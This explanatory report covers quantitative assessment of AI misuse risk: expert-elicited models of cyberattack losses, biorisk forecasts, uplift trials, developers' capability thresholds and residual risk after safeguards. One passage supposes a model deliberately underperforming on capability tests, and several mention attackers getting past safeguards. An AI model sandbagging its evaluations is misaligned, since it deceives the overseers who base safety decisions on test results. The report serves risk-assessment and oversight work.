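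Averaging experts' estimates can conceal disagreements between them. Suppose one expert thinks a model will multiply attempts by 1.0 to 1.2 and another thinks 1.8 to 2.2. Averaging the endpoints gives 1.4 to 1.7, a range that both consider unlikely. SaferAI instead chooses one expert at random for each run of its simulation and takes every parameter from that person. Each run then reflects a view that an expert holds, and the combined results cover both ranges.

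For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which it prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where both panels gave estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the AI's estimates were up to 70% lower. The AI panel's estimates also varied less than the human panel's, perhaps because they all came from one model and so weren't independent.

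### Combining the ranges

The sixth step turns the separate estimates into a distribution for the yearly loss. The analyst first fits a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities, SaferAI uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities, it uses a related curve called PERT, with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

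The analyst then has to account for dependence between the steps of the attack, which a Bayesian network is designed to do. The network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity, with arrows to the nodes it influences. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. For example, half of the companies attacked by the extortion groups might be careless about security and half careful.

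| Company | Group gets in | Group finds valuable data once inside |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 36% | 54% |
| Careful | 4% | 14% |

The group gets into 20% of companies, as before. The average of the last column is 34%, but 90% of the companies it gets into are careless, so its chance of finding valuable data after a break-in is

0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 14% = 50%.

An expert who answered 34% because they were thinking of all companies, not just those already broken into, would lower the estimated overall success rate from 5% to 3.4%. SaferAI avoids this error by asking experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. Its networks are simple, with each step depending on the one before it and on a benchmark score. They have no arrow from the success rate to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more people.

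A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each parameter from its probability distribution, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. If 100,000 results are sorted from lowest to highest, the 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of a 90% interval.

The extortion example is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the assessors are 90% confident that the model multiplies attempts per group by 1.1 to 1.4, the success rate by 1.0 to 1.5 and the number of groups by 1.0 to 1.3. Suppose also that the factors are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. For a 90% interval from *L* to *H*, the median is √(*LH*) and the half-width on the logarithmic scale is ½ ln(*H*/*L*).

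| Factor | 90% interval | Median | Half-width (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.24 | 0.121 |
| Success rate | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.203 |
| Number of groups | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.14 | 0.131 |
| All three multiplied | 1.32 to 2.27 | 1.73 | 0.270 |

The combined median is the product of the three medians. The half-widths of independent factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

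√(0.121² + 0.203² + 0.131²) = 0.270.

Since e^0.270 is about 1.31, the interval runs from 1.73/1.31 = 1.32 to 1.73 × 1.31 = 2.27. Multiplying the $200 million baseline by these figures and subtracting the baseline gives a marginal risk of roughly $65 million to $254 million, with a median of $147 million. The median is higher than the earlier estimate of $130 million mainly because the earlier estimate assumed 10% more groups, while the range used here has a middle value of 14% more.

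The interval is narrower than the range of $20 million to $346 million produced by multiplying the three lowest values together and then the three highest. Independent errors partly cancel, since all three factors are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that is more capable than the assessors thought will probably increase attempts, success and the number of groups together.

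| Relationship between the factors (log scale) | 90% interval for marginal risk |
|---|---|
| Independent | $65 million to $254 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | $38 million to $304 million |
| Perfect correlation | $20 million to $346 million |
| Correlation of −0.5 between success and number of groups only | $80 million to $230 million |

The median is $147 million in every row, so an assessor who reports only a central estimate would miss how the rows differ. The chance that marginal risk exceeds $346 million is about 0.3% if the factors are independent and 5% if they are perfectly correlated. A negative correlation is also plausible, for instance if most of the new groups are novices who rarely succeed.

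The same calculation shows that research on the success rate would be most useful, because that rate accounts for 56% of the variance on the logarithmic scale in the independent case. If a trial established that the model multiplies the success rate by 1.22, the interval would narrow to between $90 million and $214 million. Learning the exact number of new groups would narrow it less.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

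Murray and colleagues compared three situations: no useful AI, the best AI available in autumn 2025, and an AI that can solve every benchmark task. They measured risk as the expected yearly loss in dollars and assumed that attackers had full access to the AI and faced no effective safeguards.

| Attack | Attacker level | Estimated risk with the AI of autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | OC1 | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
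| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding websites with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

The estimated number of attacks rose in most scenarios, with the largest increases for phishing and data theft. The probability of success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The analysts found little sign that AI would let ransomware groups move on to larger victims, since the estimated number of groups attacking large companies barely changed. For infrastructure, they estimated that more attackers would target large sites, especially with the most capable AI, but that successful attacks would still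 increase less there than at small sites.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its causes, to find out which parameter mattered most. When the causes multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its multiplier. The original multipliers in the extortion example were 1.1 for groups, 1.25 for attempts and 1.2 for success, so their shares of the increase are 19%, 45% and 36%. These shares also divide the extra $20 million that arose because the three effects reinforced one another. In the cyber study, no parameter dominated across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The AI estimators predicted that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit how often groups could attack. If that is correct, the extortion example gives automation too much weight.

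The two reductions in risk deserve some suspicion. The AI estimators argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to replace a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. Suppose the baseline for a loss ranges from $1 million to $15 million, with $2 million most likely. The PERT mean is $4 million. If the estimator keeps the same most likely value but lowers the maximum to $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million, although nobody has given a reason for the typical loss to change. Murray and colleagues believe this effect contributed to the reductions.

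Uncertainty grew with the capability of the AI in almost every scenario. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI panel's. The human distribution was so skewed that its mean was higher than at least three quarters of the results. The human experts may have been too pessimistic, or the estimated increases in the other eight scenarios, which relied on the AI panel, may be too small. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider them better suited to comparisons, such as ranking which defences to strengthen first. Even these comparisons would describe models that are now more than a year old.

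### Two estimates of biological risk

Biological attacks are too rare for crime statistics to provide a baseline, so forecasters have to estimate nearly every input. GovAI's risk model for epidemics caused by lone attackers divides people into three groups: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. It multiplies the number of people in each group by the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out a plan without being stopped, and the share who would try. It then multiplies by the chance that the attack starts an epidemic and by the number of deaths.

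Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates in spring 2025 and gave their own. They read a draft of the author's reasoning first, so their estimates are not fully independent of his.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) used a larger panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026. It did not ask them to fill in a chain of parameters.

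| Source of the estimate | Yearly probability without the AI ability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's author | 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| GovAI's eleven reviewers, median answers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The rows describe different events and different AI abilities. GovAI's figures cover only deliberate attacks by individuals or tiny groups whom an AI coaches in laboratory work and planning. The institute's question covers any human-caused epidemic, and its 1.5% applies if AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The similar results therefore support each other less than they seem to.

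GovAI's two intervals overlap heavily, but both include the same uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack and how often an attack would start an epidemic, so the overlap doesn't mean the AI might make no difference. To estimate the AI's effect, an analyst should calculate the difference between the two results within each run of the simulation, where those shared inputs have the same values.

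Breaking the estimate into parameters shows where the risk comes from. In GovAI's central estimates, AI multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by eleven but the probability of an epidemic by only seven, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than the specialists. Multiplying those estimates suggests that biologists with doctorates account for roughly 70% of the baseline risk, while science and engineering graduates account for about 60% of the risk with AI. Changes to the parameters also reinforce one another. Raising only graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% would leave expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the share who try to one in a million would leave them below 33,000, but making both changes would push them above 100,000.

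The uncertainty grows along the chain. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. For some parameters, two reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap.

The institute's experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. In the same scenario, it fell to 0.4% if developers prevented people from bypassing safeguards and kept the most capable models off the open internet, and if suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen orders and customers.

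Two later checks showed that the experts were wrong in opposite directions. Most had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's survey of 77 forecasters before the results of a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI models to complete three core tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 153 participants, about four with AI models and five with only the internet completed the tasks.

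Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results and superforecasters' the closest, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The experts underestimated how soon AI would pass the test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on experts to translate benchmark scores into real-world effects. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful current models are.

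The same survey put the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After 65 of them learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that AI raised the laboratory success rate from 5% to 25%. The median answer was 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in success only about doubled the estimated risk.

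### For and against using numbers

The best reason to express risk in numbers is that other people can compare the estimates and show that they are wrong. Two assessors can trace a disagreement to a particular parameter, where verbal ratings might have hidden it. Regulators can also set numerical limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

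For common crimes, crime data can contradict an estimate fairly quickly. The original extortion estimate implies that successful attacks will rise from 100 a year to 165. If insurers and police recorded only 105, and neither defences nor policing had changed much, the assessors would have to explain the difference. SaferAI has similarly predicted that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more attacks, enough for security firms to notice, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Such tests will be imperfect because AI models and attackers' habits are changing at the same time.

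This argument is much weaker for epidemics. A decade without an epidemic is very likely whether the yearly probability is 1.0% or 0.15%, so it would hardly help to decide between GovAI's two figures. Forecasters can instead test intermediate predictions, as they did with the laboratory trial, but later steps, such as how many people would try, remain almost impossible to check.

Critics also worry about false precision. "$65 million to $254 million" looks like a measurement, but it reflects only the assessors' uncertainty about three multipliers. They treat the $200 million baseline as exact, and if it were really $400 million, both ends of the range would double. SaferAI's ranges also leave out some uncertainty. They describe uncertainty about the average loss and may miss rare, enormous losses, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. Publishing the assumptions next to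 the interval is a better remedy than replacing the numbers with "moderate risk", which would hide these problems without solving them.

Missing scenarios are harder to fix, because the intervals cover only the attacks that were included. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that were already common, and its nine results don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. The method also leaves out new defences that companies might adopt in response.

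An error in the capability tests would affect every scenario at once. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately performed below it, all the parameters tied to its benchmark scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability of such an error, that probability would matter more than any other parameter.

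## Using capability tests as evidence of risk

A risk model can use a test score to estimate deaths or financial losses only if the test is relevant to the threat. Testers usually have to use substitutes for the real task, so the assessment should include both the score and an argument for what it implies about performance on the real task.

### Linking each test to a task

NIST describes five relations between a test and the misuse it represents. In a close match, the test is essentially the task an attacker would face. A safe proxy is a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as a novice making a harmless virus with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. A critical subtask is one hard step in the misuse. A similar-capability test requires skills related to those needed for the misuse. A simpler task is one that experts are confident is easier than the misuse, even if they can't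 say exactly how the two compare.

For the extortion groups, the task to test is exploring an unfamiliar network and finding valuable data, because they have too few people with the skills to do it.

| Relation | Possible test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | With a company's permission, a moderately skilled tester uses the model to search its real network | The model can help with this task, at least in companies like that one | The groups would probably get little help, provided the tester tried as hard as they would |
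| Safe proxy | The same exercise in a copy of the network filled with fake records | Nearly as much, if the copy is as hard to search as the original | Nearly as much, unless the copy lacks clues that a real network offers |
| Critical subtask | The model identifies which of many servers holds the customer records | One obstacle is gone, though others may remain | The model can't do the whole job alone, though a skilled member could fill the gap |
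| Similar capability | The model diagnoses network faults, as an IT support worker would | It is somewhat more likely to be useful | It is somewhat less likely to be useful |
| Simpler task | The model answers exam questions about networks | Almost nothing about the misuse | The model almost certainly can't guide anyone through a network |

A simpler task is informative mainly when the model fails it. Suppose the assessors think there is a 30% chance that a new model could guide a group through a network. A model with that ability would pass the exam 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 80% of the time. After a pass, the assessors' estimate should be

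(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 35%,

which is barely higher than before. After a fail, it should drop to 2%. A good safe proxy is informative either way. If capable models pass it 90% of the time and others 10%, a pass raises the estimate to 79% and a fail lowers it to 5%.

Easy tests lose most of their value as models improve. NIST warns that simpler tasks are often of limited use for assessing chemical and biological risks, because the best models already match human experts on them.

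Failures on realistic tests also need careful interpretation. If the model fails all 20 runs in the copied network, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. With a 14% success rate, a group that made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The extortion profile allows for several failures, so 20 failed runs wouldn't justify writing "no help" beside the task.

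How closely a test matches the misuse task also determines whether its score supports an absolute claim or only a comparison. A close match can provide direct evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. A question benchmark usually can't, but it can show that one model is weaker than another. If a laboratory trial has already measured how much model A helps people, a developer can use a cheap benchmark to argue that model B would help them less.

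### Kinds of test and their costs

| Kind of test | What it takes | Usual relation to misuse | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Hundreds or thousands of questions, expensive to write but cheap to repeat | Simpler task or similar capability | Ruling out weak models and comparing strong ones |
| Agent task | A software environment where the model works alone, often with automatic marking | Critical subtask, or a safe proxy for computer attacks | Finding steps that need no human skill |
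| Expert red-teaming | Specialists who question the model for days, posing as attackers | Critical subtask or similar capability | Finding dangers that nobody wrote a test for |
| Planning trial | People who write plans with or without the model, and experts to mark them | Critical subtask | Measuring uplift in knowledge |
| Laboratory trial | People who do practical work for weeks, with or without the model | Safe proxy or critical subtask | Measuring uplift in practical skill |

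NIST considers uplift studies, which include planning and laboratory trials, generally more reliable than expert opinion about a model's answers, because they measure what people accomplish. They are slower but don't necessarily cost more. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, put the cost of the laboratory trial described below at $1.9 million. It estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, and gave $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but models now beat most benchmarks within months. Most of a laboratory trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap.

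Staff and time are harder to find. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still reliable, and using the benchmarks for each release in between. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do effectively once a model has been available for anyone to download.

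### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarises a trial of how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group could use the internet, while the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

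The control group scored 25% on average. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and those using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 times threshold that Anthropic had set for stronger safeguards.

Opus 4's result did not fall clearly short of the threshold, which was an uplift of 2.8 times. With a control score of 25%, reaching the threshold would require a score of 70%, which is within the reported range of 50% to 76%. The control score is also uncertain. If the control group had scored 22.5%, the same result for Opus 4 would have reached the threshold exactly.

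Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, mistakes serious enough to undermine it. A plan can score well despite a critical failure because a rubric can give credit for each part, while an attack needs every necessary step to work. A plan with nine sound steps out of ten might score 90% and still be useless. These failures are reassuring if an attacker follows a two-day plan exactly, but less so if the attacker has months to find the mistake and ask the model for help.

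Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to Opus 4 anyway. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the decision precautionary because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Other tests also supported the decision. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days and found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process but made errors that would still stop many actors. They found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker, and Anthropic kept it under the lighter safeguards.

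That was a reasonable use of an inconclusive result, because a developer should need less certainty to add filters than to leave them out. Missing filters could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than inconveniencing some biologists with unnecessary ones.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report. Since Opus 4, it has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model with similar or greater general abilities, which it judges from automated tests. It reserves the expensive trial for models below the frontier, whose safeguards could depend on the result. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it leaves a gap in the risk estimate. The column for Opus 4.6 repeats the Opus 4 result, with a note to that effect, so the trial can't show whether plans written with a later model would still contain critical failures.

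### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

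The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. Together these resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The completion rates that surprised the forecasters were 5.2% with AI models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

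The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but just 6.6% of the internet group completed the task. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The finding of no significant difference therefore rules out very large effects on completion but not moderate ones.

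Results on smaller steps were more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the trial's five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold effect on success at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

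On computer-based tasks, models from the same period helped far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results.

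The two studies bear on different tasks in a threat profile, so they conflict only if both are read as measures of "biological uplift" in general. The computer study is evidence about technical questions that an actor could answer at a desk, while the laboratory trial is evidence about beginners' laboratory work. Applying the 4.16 to the whole chain of tasks would overstate the model's contribution, and applying the 0.79 to planning would understate it.

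Neither study covers experienced scientists working in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes changes suggested by GPT-5 that made a DNA cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This was an optimisation project with a beneficial aim, not a controlled trial. But it suggests that a weak result for novices offers little reassurance about a profile whose actor already has a doctorate.

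### Test evidence in recent system cards

The developers now treat several of their models as having dangerous abilities.

| Model | Level the developer treats it as having reached | Level the developer judged it had not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Replacing rare experts in work on novel weapons |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same | The same |
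| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | The same | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Critical" ability in cyberattacks | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The alert threshold for cyberattacks | The critical capability level for cyberattacks |

The disputed question for Anthropic is now about novel weapons rather than known ones, and automated tests can no longer settle it. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks it attempted. It scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for human experts. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless biological agents, a proxy for novel weapons, it scored 60%, compared with 14% for people with doctorates.

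Testers call a benchmark saturated when a model answers nearly everything correctly, so the test can't measure further improvement. They also use the word when a model no longer scores below the experts. The test can then no longer rule out danger, even if a score of 48% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic still reports the virology score, but only to follow the trend.

Anthropic relied on tests with human participants or judges to argue that Opus 4.6 could not greatly help with novel weapons. Experts with doctorates used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the ability. Specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it was useful for fast, broad research but was overconfident, invented citations and did not consistently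 produce new ideas.

In April, Anthropic ran trials with Claude Mythos Preview on virology protocols and a catastrophic biological scenario. In one comparison, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, notes that the model had saturated many of the concrete tests, so concluding that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls.

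In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the novel-weapons threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Both can be true because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its scarcest expert. But February's threshold covered models that could "significantly help" teams backed by experts to create novel weapons, so the same finding might have met it.

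In July, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and concluded that it posed no more chemical or biological risk. Such a comparison is a sound way to save effort, but any error in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty".

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out this level of ability. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to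 reach Critical.

Developers can more easily go from saying they "cannot rule out" a capability to saying a model "has reached" it for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because testers can legally look for flaws in real software, which is close to the misuse itself. For the extortion profile, a Critical rating would largely settle whether the model can help, because the groups attack ordinary companies, which are easier targets than those in OpenAI's definition. The remaining uncertainty would be whether the groups could get past the safeguards.

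Google DeepMind reports its tests by domain. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' policies. Reaching an alert threshold is an early warning. It shouldn't be treated as evidence that the model is dangerous, but comparisons shouldn't leave it out because the model "passed".

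### Proxies and tacit knowledge

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some resembled a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its creators had inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test more informative because it targets practical know-how, but they were wary of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test. They argued that high scores were ambiguous, though low ones were a good sign.

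Ho and Berg described two objections from people who doubt that AI models add much biological risk. One is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, especially manual skill. The other is that it requires equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Text-based tests measure little of either. In reply, they pointed out that expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

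Laboratory trials have since provided some evidence on the first objection. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no uplift, but all participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well at basic tasks. In the larger trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents. Better models could correct these errors of knowledge without any improvement in participants' manual skill. The trial provides no evidence on the objection about equipment, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials.

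Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of the time did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger either. Both conclusions follow from how weakly the tests relate to the misuse.

### Weak elicitation

A model may also score badly because testers failed to bring out what it can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were either failing to get good answers or discarding them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

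Real novices may be just as clumsy as the trial's participants, so a threat profile about novices should be tested with novices. A test of the model alone would overstate the help they get. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and METR points out that people may take months to learn how to use a new model well or to build tools around it. METR considers it an open question whether such trials understate or overstate the real effect. NIST also recommends looking closely at the best performers, since a few very capable people may pose a significant risk even if the typical participant gains little.

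Automated tests can also understate what a model can do. In September, outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 questioned a task that involved designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had a two-hour limit on tool use, access to a specialised processor, and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Using Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million tokens, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. The simplest remedy is to repeat the task with larger budgets and publish the scores. This would show whether the original limit held the score down, in which case the reported figure is only a lower bound.

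### Small panels of experts

The same reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but were uneasy that the conclusion depended on so few people. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. The newest automated test for novel weapons dated from May.

Suppose one qualified expert in five would recognise a dangerous idea in the model's answers. A panel of three would then miss it 51% of the time (0.8³), and a panel of ten 11% of the time. Experts on novel weapons are likely to differ in what they recognise, because few people know each speciality.

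The way a developer combines expert opinions matters as much as the number it collects. In February, Anthropic reported that no example from one trial was "uniformly concerning for all experts", though some experts found some examples concerning. If a developer required unanimity before treating an answer as dangerous, adding experts would make the test more lenient. An answer that would worry 80% of experts would worry everyone on a three-person panel 51% of the time, but everyone on a ten-person panel only 11%. Reporting how many experts raised a concern, and why, avoids this problem.

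Small panels are reasonable because few people have the expertise and fewer have permission to discuss it. They are also worth keeping because a specialist can explain why a plan would fail, which a benchmark score cannot show. However, if a panel has only three members, the developer should describe its verdict as the opinion of three people.

### Thresholds without a stated link to risk

Even an accurate test needs a rule for deciding which result is worrying. Ho and Berg found no published explanation of the thresholds in Anthropic's planning trial. The company had named 2.8 times the control score as the level that would call for stronger safeguards, and five times as the level of significant additional risk. With a control score of 25%, the higher threshold would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg allowed that the scale might go above 100%, but Anthropic had not said so.

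Multiples also depend heavily on the control group's score. If better websites raised that score from 25% to 36%, no model could reach 2.8 times the control score, because that would require a score above 100%. A threshold for the final score, or for the number of plans without critical failures, would not have this flaw.

Anthropic says it relies on a probabilistic model to convert test results into estimates of real uplift, but that it is unsure of the conversion. Parry and colleagues' survey of forecasters shows that people can at least attempt it. Publishing the scale of the scores or the reasoning behind a multiple probably wouldn't help an attacker, though publishing the rubric might.

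For extortion, the link between test results and risk can be explicit. Suppose the developer decides to act if the model would raise yearly losses by $20 million through better searches of victims' networks. Losses are now $200 million, so the groups' success rate would have to rise from 5% to 5.5%, which means finding valuable data in 55% of break-ins instead of 50%. In the risk model, experts estimated 55% for an AI model that can solve the second of five benchmark tasks, so solving that task is the threshold. A critic who thinks the experts were wrong or that $20 million is too much to tolerate could calculate a different threshold.

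## Assessing the risk left after safeguards, before and after release

Capability tests estimate how much a model could help someone who can use it without restrictions. Most people can't, because the developer adds refusals, filters, access rules and account monitoring. The release decision should depend on the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

Under NIST's Practice 5.2, the developer estimates the risk of each planned form of access, taking the safeguards into account. Under Practice 5.3, the developer changes or delays the release if it can't manage that risk adequately.

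### Residual risk for each form of access

In the extortion example, the model would add $130 million a year to the groups' damage if they could use it freely. The assessors judge that the safeguards remove 80% of this, which leaves

$130 million × (1 − 0.8) = $26 million.

The 80% is an average over different products. NIST asks developers to consider how many people each deployment would reach and what level of access they would have. The developer in the example plans three forms of access.

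| Form of access | Added loss without safeguards | Share the safeguards remove | Added loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | $50 million | 90% | $5 million |
| Programming interface, for customers who build their own software | $70 million | 80% | $14 million |
| Vetted security firms, with fewer filters | $10 million | 30% | $7 million |
| Total | $130 million | 80% | $26 million |

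The vetted firms account for 8% of the potential harm but 27% of the residual risk. A developer that looked only at the total might work on the chat app's filters, even though perfect filters there would save only $5 million. A downloadable version would lack most of these safeguards, leaving close to the full $130 million of potential harm.

The share of risk that safeguards remove is usually the hardest number to support. NIST advises developers to gather evidence before relying on a safeguard, by having a red team try to misuse the protected model and by checking how similar safeguards have performed on proxy models. NIST also warns that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging them under real conditions.

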